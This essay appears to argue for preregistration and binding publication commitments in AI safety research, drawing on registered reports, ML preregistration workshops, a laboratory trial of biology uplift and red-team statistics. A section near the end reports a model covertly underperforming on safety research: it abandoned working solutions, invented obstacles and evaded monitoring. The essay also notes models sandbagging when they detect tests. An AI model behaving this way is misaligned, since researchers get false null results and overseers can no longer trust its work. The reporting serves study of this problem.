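The acceptance binds the journal much more than it binds the author, who can still withdraw the paper. Few academics would give up a guaranteed publication, but a company may not need one.

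### What happened in psychology

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The researchers had chosen which format to use, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Researchers who want to repeat a famous experiment because they doubt its finding, or who have a risky idea, have good reason to seek acceptance in advance. Those who are confident of success need that guarantee less. Scheel and colleagues therefore call reduced bias only a plausible part of the explanation.

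The ordinary papers' 96% success rate suggests that they were a filtered sample. Even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with 80% power would have succeeded only about 80% of the time. Reaching 96% would require every hypothesis to be true and far more power than is usual in psychology. The registered reports' 44% is more plausible, since studies with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if about half of the hypotheses were true.

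O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, compared the two more closely, matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses. In a check of 12 papers of each kind, O'Mahony found signs of HARKing (presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as the original one) in some ordinary papers but in none of the registered reports. Matching cannot remove every difference between researchers who choose registered reports and those who don't, and O'Mahony concludes that the causal effect has not yet been established.

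Registered reports and ordinary preregistrations can also go unfinished. The Transmitter reports that Peter Clayson of the University of South Florida and colleagues found 385 studies of both kinds that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. So far, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those had fully kept to their plans. Clayson blames lack of time more than dishonesty. Another neuroscientist, Emily Jones, suggests that researchers who don't write up a null result at least note it on the registration. An AI developer could do this in minutes.

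### Three workshops

In 2019, four computer-vision researchers invited colleagues to submit papers without experiments to a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision. Two of the organizers worked in industry, one of them at Google. The organizers complained that reviewers favored small improvements on benchmarks, which could lead researchers to abandon good ideas early, and that research groups wasted time repeating failures nobody had published. They set a July deadline for proposals, gave researchers from August 10 to October 26 to run the experiments, and told authors that negative results were welcome (Henriques, Albanie and colleagues, *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision*, 2019). The proceedings, CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision* (2019), contain five papers.

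In December 2020, the organizers moved to a larger venue with a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) described it as a full pilot study in *The pre-registration experiment*. Reviewers were to assess the argument for an idea and the quality of the experimental design instead of comparing scores. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who talked about researchers' incentives.

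Twenty-three papers appeared in the proceedings the following July. Judging by their abstracts in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2021), six had clearly negative or inconclusive results. One team tried to play two Atari games with a partly quantum system and made no progress on either. Another built a video generator that suffered "mode collapse", which means it kept producing much the same output. Several abstracts state no result, so the true number could be higher.

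Six out of 23 is 26%, whereas 56% of the psychology reports failed to support their first hypothesis. Machine-learning researchers often try an idea informally before they propose it, which would eliminate some failures early. Other failures may be missing because researchers dropped out after bad results. The pilot's schedule lists a talk by Chase Dowling on how hostile agents affect learning in games, but the proceedings contain no such paper. Neither the schedule nor the proceedings' contents list gives the number of proposals accepted, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how many others are missing.

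Researchers who drop out after their proposals are accepted can undo much of the benefit of early acceptance. Suppose a workshop accepts 20 proposals, of which ten succeed and ten fail. If the researchers write up nine of the successes and only three of the failures, 75% of the published papers will be positive, even though the workshop treated every proposal fairly.

The organizers ran the format again at NeurIPS in December 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the previous year's pilot successful and said several people had asked them to repeat it. They did not define success there. The share of accepted proposals that led to reported results would have been a useful measure.

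That count is possible for 2021 because the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists the accepted proposals. Authors had to submit proposals of at most five pages by September 19. Reviewers had about a week to read them, authors had a week to reply, and the organizers announced decisions on October 22. Authors whose proposals were accepted had until May 7, 2022 to submit their results. The second review covered only whether they had made "a good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments.

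The workshop accepted ten proposals, but only three led to papers with results, according to the contents list in dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*. The other seven teams may have abandoned their experiments, run out of time or published elsewhere, which the rules allowed. Because the proposals are public, anyone can see which seven are missing and ask the teams what happened, which nobody could do for ordinary papers that failed to appear that year.

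### One paper from plan to result

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2020) was part of the 2020 pilot and addressed a question related to AI safety. Image-recognition networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people don't notice but the network gets them wrong. Liu and colleagues asked whether the cerebellum, a brain region involved in learning movements, has a structure that resists such attacks.

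Their proposal named three features that might help: a very wide layer of neurons, sparse wiring that gives each of those neurons only about four inputs, and a process that weakens connections after long stimulation. They planned to build these features into a simulated network and attack it with two standard methods, at two strengths each, on two standard sets of images. They said either result would be useful, because a positive one might suggest new defenses for AI and a negative one would give neuroscientists a reason to look for adversarial examples in living brains.

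They reported a negative result. The table gives some of the supporting scores, from tests that used the stronger attack method on images of handwritten digits.

| Network | Correct under the weaker attack | Correct under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network with a standard layer width and neither other feature | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Full cerebellum model | 55.8% | 4.9% |
| Conventional image-recognition network | 48.2% | 0.0% |

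Liu and colleagues stressed that the model collapsed under the stronger attack and that the features added only about two percentage points on the second set of images, small color photographs. A team that needed good news could have led with the first column, in which the full model did almost four times as well as the plain one. The plan would not have prevented this, because it set no threshold for success and named no statistical test. Liu and colleagues already had an accepted paper, so they had less to gain from a flattering reading.

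Liu and colleagues also had an unplanned result. When they trained and attacked the full model one image at a time, it got 95.2% of the digits right under the weaker attack and 48.0% under the stronger. This might have been the main result in an ordinary paper, but they put it in an appendix because it went beyond the protocol, and they warned that they might not have tuned the attack properly for that setting.

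The paper ends with a list of changes to the plan. The team processed images in batches of 50 instead of 10 to save time, and tested wider networks than planned. It also skipped a check for false signs of robustness because it had found no robustness to check. The team wrote that there were no other changes, but the list is incomplete. The team had planned to test whether attacks designed for one copy of the model would also fool another, and the paper includes no results for this. The attack's step size is also 0.01 in the plan and 0.1 in the appendix, though the plan allowed the team to tune the attack. Neither difference makes the hypothesis look better, but a reader can find both in a few minutes by comparing the two halves of the paper, and the second review did not get them added to the list.

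### Where a null result can go now

dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no NeurIPS edition after 2021. The fall from 23 results papers to three is a likely reason, though it does not explain why so few teams finished. Months of waiting are costly in a field that moves so fast, and a workshop paper counts for less in a career than one at the main conference. A team whose idea worked could aim higher, and a team whose idea failed had little incentive to spend the spring writing about it.

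Researchers have since worked on lighter forms of preregistration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* offers a short template and a qualitative study of machine-learning researchers using it. Using a template can make the analysis more disciplined, but it doesn't commit anyone to publishing the results.

Some venues welcome null results. The workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", held at the ICLR conference in 2025, invites papers on ideas that should have worked and didn't. "Insights from Negative Results in NLP" does the same for language processing. Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which one of its founders presented at the 2021 preregistration workshop, assess whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, not whether the results are impressive. All three venues review finished papers, so a developer can see its result before deciding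 whether to submit.

General science journals such as *PLOS ONE* and *Royal Society Open Science* accept registered reports, so a developer planning a human uplift study could already seek review before results without waiting for an AI safety journal to offer it.

### A registry tied to a journal

Aaron Scher considered creating such a journal in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would register their protocols, and a linked journal would guarantee to publish the results. Scher hoped this would stop groups from unknowingly repeating each other's failures. The null results might also help people forecast how AI systems will behave. Scher suggested that automated researchers might be able to read many thousands of small studies for this purpose, which no human could do.

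Besides the risk of spreading dangerous information, Scher had practical reasons for doubting that the plan was worth its cost:

- A failed experiment reveals almost nothing if the people who ran it were not competent, so the journal would need a quality bar.
- The people able to enforce that bar may have better uses for their time.
- The registry would need support from many researchers at once, and it would miss private work.
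- Writing up a null result takes effort, and researchers may not bother for a journal that their colleagues don't respect.

Scher was also unsure how a registry would affect the variety of research. It might stop people from all trying the same bad idea, or it might lead them to copy whatever others had registered.

The workshops support some of these worries. The 2021 website lists about 70 reviewers for a workshop that accepted ten proposals and produced three results papers. Even if each reviewer read only one or two proposals, that is a lot of expert attention for three papers. The low completion rate also suggests that a guaranteed place in a minor venue is not enough to make people finish their studies.

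Scher's objection about quality is weaker when review comes before results. Stage-one reviewers can reject an experiment that would be uninformative if it failed, whereas reviewers who receive a finished null result can only guess how hard the team tried. But judging an experiment in advance is harder for reviewers, which strengthens another of Scher's objections.

Scher's post suggests two cheaper measures: respected researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Both make sense for a graduate student who has a failed project and no time to write about it. A grant of a few thousand dollars would make little difference to a large developer, whose obstacles are more likely to be legal review, competition and publicity. Encouragement from senior scientists could matter more, especially if they work for the developer.

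### What a venue can demand of a developer

A registered report guarantees publication whatever the results. This helps academics, who need someone else to publish their null results, but a developer can publish null results on its own website and so doesn't need the guarantee.

Early acceptance is most relevant to tests of safeguards, where a null result is the one the developer doesn't want. It removes only the fear that the paper will be rejected. A developer whose new filter fails may still worry about how customers and regulators will react, and a journal can't protect it from that.

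Stage-one review would be more useful to the public than the promise to publish. In the invented study of 40 volunteers, reviewers could have insisted on more people, a longer trial and a version of the model without safeguards. Each change would have made a reassuring result harder to get by accident. The review need not delay a release much. The 2021 workshop took 33 days from deadline to decision, and reviewers could approve a standing plan once for use on several models.

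A venue can also make withdrawal visible by publishing the accepted plan immediately, setting a deadline for results, and printing a notice if none arrive by then. Readers would then know that a named developer had promised a particular test and had not reported the results. The venue could also refuse that developer's later submissions, though this would matter only if the developer wanted to publish there.

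Many researchers at an AI company care about publishing, since papers help them get their next job and earn their colleagues' respect. If a venue publicly accepted their study before the results were known, that would help them argue against other departments that wanted to hold a result back. The company could still overrule them, because it owns the data and the venue's agreement is only with the researchers.

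## Registered trials of AI safety questions, and how to read a null result

Researchers have already run preregistered trials of AI safety questions without a journal's promise to publish the results. The most thorough one tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory skills that could contribute to making a virus. It found no significant benefit, which is the result a developer would hope for. The published counts show how reassuring that result is.

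### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial for which the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and all had very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, and filters blocked the internet-only group from using AI tools.

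All participants took a four-hour course on using AI, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with almost no instructions. They attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

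The team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website that time-stamps research plans, before the participants started. It registered a detailed statistical plan there after the trial began, but before the analysts knew who was in which group. Only two coordinators knew, and they took no part in designing the study, scoring the work or analyzing the data. They mixed samples from both groups before handing them over. The statistician assigned the groups at random using numbers that a US government service publishes at regular intervals. The times that determined which numbers to use were registered beforehand, so outsiders can check that nobody rearranged the groups.

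| Measure | Internet only | Internet plus AI | Status of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Registered main outcome, P = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | Planned secondary outcome, P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, the 128 regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | Planned supporting analysis, P = 0.025 |
| Average success on a typical task | – | 1.42 times as high (range 0.74 to 2.62) | Statistical model chosen after seeing the data |

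The participants with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The result for regular attenders was statistically significant (P = 0.025), but it is weak evidence because the team tested several secondary outcomes without correcting for their number. A team that wanted an alarming headline could have led with this result. Readers can discount it because they know the team had named a different main outcome.

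Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is less careful in reporting the effect of AI. It gives the team's best estimate as between 0.69 and 2.4 times the internet group's success, without mentioning that this range comes from a model the team chose afterwards, which pools all five tasks. The main outcome alone gives a much wider range, from 0.24 to 2.62.

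### Money, advice and changes to the plan

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. No author worked for a developer, so the trial was independent, though it had help from the companies whose models it tested.

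An advisory board, which included one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio, assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Such a board makes sense for research on dangerous skills, but it means the team could not have promised unconditionally to publish its results.

Hong and colleagues disclose several changes to the plan. On the second day, the team added an easier standard for moving on from the opening pipetting task to the other tasks, because so few people had passed it. The team also relaxed one requirement of the DNA task before anyone had submitted a sample, because the kits could not meet it. Later it replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

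The most important change came after the participants had finished, when the team cut the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level. The team said it had given participants too little material to reach the old mark. Nobody could complete the core sequence without passing this task, so the change altered the main outcome. Registration had not kept the mark fixed, but the people who chose the new one did not know who had used AI, which made it very hard to favor either group. Without this blinding, readers would have had good reason to suspect that somebody had looked at the results and picked a convenient mark.

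### Which effects the trial could not rule out

The difference on the main outcome is 4/77 − 5/76, or −1.4 percentage points. Few people succeeded, so both rates are uncertain. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, and five in 76 with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Combining these ranges gives a 95% confidence interval of −9.9 to +6.9 points for the difference.

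| Possible truth | Difference | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises success from 18.8% to 40.4%, as the team assumed when planning | +21.6 points | No |
| AI raises success from 12% to 27%, as forecasters expected | +15 points | No |
| AI doubles success, from 6.6% to 13.2% | +6.6 points | Yes |
| AI makes no difference | 0 points | Yes |
| AI halves success, from 6.6% to 3.3% | −3.3 points | Yes |

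The trial is good evidence against the large effects that many people feared, but it provides little evidence about whether AI doubles a novice's chances. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance under the trial's test. Even with 12 successes, a rate 2.4 times the internet group's, the team would have had to report a null result.

A trial's power to detect a real effect depends on how many people succeed as well as how many take part. The team planned for 90% power but had expected almost three times as many successes in the internet group as it saw. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had about 36% power to detect a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and 73% power to detect a rise to roughly 17%. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would have required at least 250 people in each group, more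 than three times as many as took part.

A reader might initially give even odds to two possibilities, that AI makes no difference and that it raises success to about 12%. Given these figures, learning only that the trial found no significant benefit should lower the probability of a rise to 12% from 50% to about 40%. If the alternative is a rise to 17%, its probability should fall from 50% to about 22%.

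A developer that wants to claim its model gives no meaningful help needs an equivalence test, like the one in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. In a test for danger, only the upper end of the confidence interval has to stay within the margin. Active Site's interval ends at 6.9 percentage points, so its result would have passed with a registered margin of 10 points and failed with a margin of 5. Where only 6.6% of people succeed unaided, even a 5-point increase means about three-quarters more successes.

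The choice of margin decides the conclusion, so it belongs in the plan. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit and do not claim to have shown equivalence. A trial built around a 5-point margin would have needed about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if AI made no difference. Few developers would pay for a trial that large before every release, which is a reason to word the conclusions of smaller trials modestly.

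### What forecasters expected

Before the results were in, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues consider the order of the groups robust.

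Recorded predictions make it harder to dismiss a null result as obvious after the fact. The institute also asked respondents in advance how various results would change their estimate of biological risk. This amounts to registering the interpretation along with the study. A developer could do the same by writing down beforehand which result would lead it to add safeguards.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%. A modest update seems right for a trial that ruled out large effects but not moderate ones.

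### Luca Righetti's lessons

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The first is that developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a large trial. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run before each release predict real-world results. This would work only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model's weights.

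Righetti's second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to building a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Other threats, such as AI helping a team of experts, will be harder to study because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Righetti also urges developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Righetti has a stake in this, since the post encourages readers to join Active Site, but the costs and delays are real obstacles.

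A trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, and Righetti warns that it may underestimate what determined users could achieve with more practice. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, people who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so extra use alone might not have helped.

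The trial also covered only the models available at the time. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They got GPT-5 only in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final days. By December 2026 developers had replaced all of these with much stronger models. A developer that cited the trial as evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1 would be using an accurate result to support an untested claim.

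### A computer-based study with large gains

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) was published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' null result and tested similar models, but found that AI made novices more accurate. Novices solved eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

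The study had 57 participants. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each worked in only one condition. The paper's description of its design doesn't mention registration, and the team made some decisions during the study, including ending data collection early for one set of questions because a few participants had found them online. Such choices could have shifted the estimate, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

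Both findings can be true because the tasks differed. A model can supply the answer to a written question, and the models working alone often outscored the novices they were helping. In the laboratory, participants also had to handle equipment, notice when something had gone wrong and recognize bad advice. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Safeguards do not explain the difference in results. The laboratory group used models without safety classifiers, and most participants in the computer-based study reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

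Suppose one developer had run both studies. It could have published only the laboratory trial and truthfully reported that novices with AI did no better than novices without it. If it had published only the computer-based study, readers could have concluded that AI would soon enable beginners to do the work of virologists. A registry listing both studies would have led outsiders to ask for the missing one. Outsiders would also have needed both study plans, because a developer that had registered only "a study of biological uplift" could have supplied whichever study it preferred.

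### Chatbots and loneliness

Some developers' staff have also co-authored registered trials. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of how ChatGPT affects its users. The team registered its research questions and hypotheses on AsPredicted. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI and seven at MIT.

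The team planned to compare three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal and free choice). It randomly assigned each participant to one of the nine combinations and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day. It measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

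At a given amount of daily use, people who used either voice became slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The voices' advantages shrank among people who used them for longer. Across all conditions, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot.

OpenAI published this last result even though it is the least welcome to the company. But the result doesn't come from the random assignment, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more. The association with loneliness is also small, about 0.03 points on a four-point scale for a typical difference in daily use, though with 981 participants it was still highly statistically significant. Registering the smallest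 change that mattered would have helped readers decide whether to worry.

The trial could not show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant had a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays might explain the drop. The trial therefore cannot support the claim that ChatGPT reduces loneliness.

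Dropout is also a problem. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, and the team excluded people who skipped several days or sent too few messages. If people who found the chatbot upsetting were more likely to quit, the remaining participants would look healthier than the full group. By contrast, Active Site's main analysis included everyone it had randomized, even those who left.

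Changes between the plan and the paper are harder to identify. After noticing that people in some conditions chatted for longer, the team reran its analysis to see whether the effects of voice and topic depended on time spent. This second analysis produced the finding that the voices' advantages faded. The paper presents it as a response to the data, so readers should treat it as exploratory unless the registered plan provided for it. The main text doesn't list departures from the plan, and it describes the registration as covering questions and hypotheses, which is less than a full analysis plan. In economics, registration without such a plan made no visible difference to p-hacking.

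### Coding help and learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning. Anthropic sells AI tools to programmers, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The researchers asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The 52 participants then took a quiz. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

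Techzine reports that the AI group scored "17 percent lower". The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's average was about a quarter lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and professional training, gives the gap as 0.738 standard deviations, with a P-value of 0.010.

The trial also produced a null result, as the participants with AI did not finish significantly faster. This is much weaker evidence than the positive result on learning, because a comparison of two groups of 26 has 80% power only for differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If AI had saved a medium amount of time, half a standard deviation, the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The null result therefore does not clearly contradict Anthropic's earlier estimate, based on records of how people use Claude, that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%.

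Shen and Tamkin's abstract does not mention a registration, whereas Hong and colleagues' abstract describes their trial as preregistered. Readers can't tell from the abstract alone whether Shen and Tamkin had planned to lead with the quiz or with the time taken. Neither result helps to sell a coding assistant, so there is little reason to suspect that Anthropic chose the quiz to make its product look good. The uncertainty about the original plan would have mattered much more if AI had saved a significant amount of time and made no difference to learning.

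### No failures in 300 tries

Most safety tests have no human participants. A developer sends a model hundreds of dangerous requests and counts the harmful answers, and the most reassuring result is zero. Suppose a model gets 300 independent requests and answers none of them harmfully. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the test only just rules out a 1% rate by the usual 95% standard. A rate slightly below 1%, which the test can't rule out, would still lead to nearly 1,000 harmful answers if people sent the model 100,000 dangerous requests.

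When a test finds no failures, the rule of three approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of tries. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how many tries without a failure are needed to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5%.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean independent tries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
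| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 requests, so a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 174. A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of tries. Zero failures in 50 tries are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of about 0.1%.

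The tries also have to be independent, but benchmark questions often come in families that reword the same request. If a test has 30 families of ten similar requests, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each family makes the 300 tries equivalent to about 158 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to nearly 2%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate, but it shows why a plan should state how the team wrote or sampled its requests.

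Skilled human testers can provide stronger evidence with fewer tries. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of testers has a 90% chance of drawing a harmful answer from an unsafe model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. If a reader starts at even odds and the team finds nothing, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 10%. If the team's chance with an acceptable model were 85%, the probability would fall only to 40%, because finding nothing would be surprising in either case. A hundred messages that each build on the last count as one attempt.

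To know the 90% figure, a developer has to run the same procedure on a model it knows to be unsafe. This is called a positive control. Without one, a null result could mean either that the model is safe or that the testers were not very good. Kaur argues that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers. Only one, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, gave the exact numbers of harmful results and tries for any harm rate. It reported four failures on 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Kaur recommends registering the kinds of harm, the rate the test should detect, the sampling method and the decision rule before the developer decides on a release. Kaur acknowledges that the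 failure rates in the calculations are assumptions, but the arithmetic of a clean result does not depend on them.

### When the AI assistant does worse work

Developers increasingly have AI models write the code for safety experiments, which is a newer source of false null results. If a model builds a safeguard badly and does not disclose the flaws, the safeguard will fail its test, and the researchers may abandon an idea that would have worked.

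OpenAI reported a case of this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was safety research and about 16% when told it would improve AI capabilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

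The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Some of the tasks were uncomfortable, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But Astra did not refuse openly, and the company's monitoring systems mostly missed what it was doing, which is a problem for researchers. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

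Suppose an experiment has 80% power when the assistant does its job properly. If the assistant silently spoils three in every eight experiments, the proportion by which Astra's completion rate fell, the chance of detecting a real effect drops to roughly 50%. The researchers would still believe they had 80% power and would read too much into a null result.

Developers may be less likely to notice a flaw in a study's code when they get the result they hoped for. A team whose new safeguard fails has good reason to inspect the code, but a team that asks an assistant to build a test for dangerous abilities, and then finds none, has less reason to look. Kaur points out that the model under test may also deliberately underperform if it detects the test. A positive control on another model would then make the test look more sensitive than it is.

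Registration does not prevent any of this, since an assistant can follow a registered plan badly, but the plan can require checks that would expose the problem. It can name the model that will write the code, require the team to keep its abandoned attempts, and have the assistant also build a safeguard that the team already knows to work. If that known safeguard fails too, the problem is probably in the experiment. For important null results, a person or a different model could rebuild the safeguard being tested from its written description, and the developer could report both results.

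## Promising to publish whatever is found

A developer can register a good plan, follow it and still keep the result to itself. A publication commitment is meant to prevent this, but a vague one prevents very little. A developer that promises to share its "important safety findings" can decide which findings are important after it has seen them.

### What the promise has to specify

A usable commitment settles seven matters before the study starts. The sample wording below is invented, including the numbers.

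| Matter | Sample wording | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Studies covered | Every safety study that takes more than 100 hours of staff time, and every run of any test we cite as evidence of safety | Call an unwelcome study a pilot |
| Deadline | 90 days after we collect the last data, or before release if the release relies on the study | Publish once the model is obsolete |
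| Minimum content | The main outcome for each group, the number of people or attempts, the confidence interval and all departures from the plan | Publish one sentence reporting "no significant effect" |
| Redactions | Our security team may remove hazardous methods, personal data and trade secrets, but never the main outcome. It marks each cut and gives the reason. | Call an embarrassing number confidential |
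| Stopped studies | Within 30 days we post the reason, the data collected so far and the names of the teams that had seen results | Stop a study when early results look bad |
| Checking | An outside assessor compares our registry with our computing and payment records twice a year | Leave studies out of the registry |
| Breach | The assessor posts a public notice the day after a missed deadline, and we stop citing related studies until we publish | Miss the deadline at no cost |

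The first clause depends only on facts the developer knows before it has results, unlike a promise to publish "null results". Because a developer could easily repeat an automated test until it got a score it liked, the sample wording covers every run of any test the developer cites.

US law gives drug companies a year to post results. That is too long for AI safety studies, because a developer may have replaced the model by then.

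In a commitment to publish, the redaction clause is the easiest to abuse. Hazardous details turn up mainly in studies that found a danger, so a broad right to redact would remove mostly alarming results. Barring redaction of the main outcome limits this problem. Trade secrets lose their value as methods spread, so redactions that protect them could expire after a year or two.

The penalty should not depend on an official's willingness to impose it. The FDA's fines for missing trial results do, and they have gone unused. An automatic notice would not require an official to act, but it would cause the developer only some embarrassment. A cash deposit would add a financial penalty, but a developer would willingly forfeit $1 million if it expected a bad result to delay a $100 million launch.

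### What silence reveals about a registered study

Registration strengthens the promise because outsiders can draw conclusions from a missing result only if they know that a study took place. Suppose a developer registers 100 studies, of which 20 find harm and 80 do not. It publishes 40% of the studies that find harm and 95% of the others, leaving 16 unpublished, 12 of which found harm. When the deadline passes without a result, the chance that a study found harm therefore rises from 20% to 75%.

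Now suppose there is no registry. Outsiders have a list of 1,000 questions that matter, and the developer has studied 100 of them without revealing which. If harm is equally common among the other 900, studies of those would have found it in 180 cases. The developer publishes 84 results, as before, so outsiders hear nothing about 916 questions. Of these, 192 involve harm (180 unstudied and 12 suppressed), or about 21%. Silence about a question therefore raises the estimated chance of harm by only one percentage point, even though the developer suppressed the same studies as before.

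| Share of questions the developer has studied | Chance of harm, given silence about one question |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100%, or a registry entry for the question | 75% |

The calculation assumes that readers know the publication rates, but they never know them exactly. If busy staff wrote up only 60% of the reassuring studies, 32 of those would go unpublished alongside the 12 that found harm, and only 27% of the unpublished studies would have found harm. Innocent delays therefore help a developer that has something to hide. A firm deadline, and staff time set aside for writing, would make it much harder to pass off a withheld result as a delayed one.

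It also assumes that harm is equally common in studied and unstudied questions. Developers may study whatever worries them most, which would make the unstudied questions safer than average. Or they may avoid questions whose answers they fear, in which case outsiders should worry more about silence on an unstudied question. Studies can also be wrong, so the probability that the harm is real may differ from the 75% probability that a study found it.

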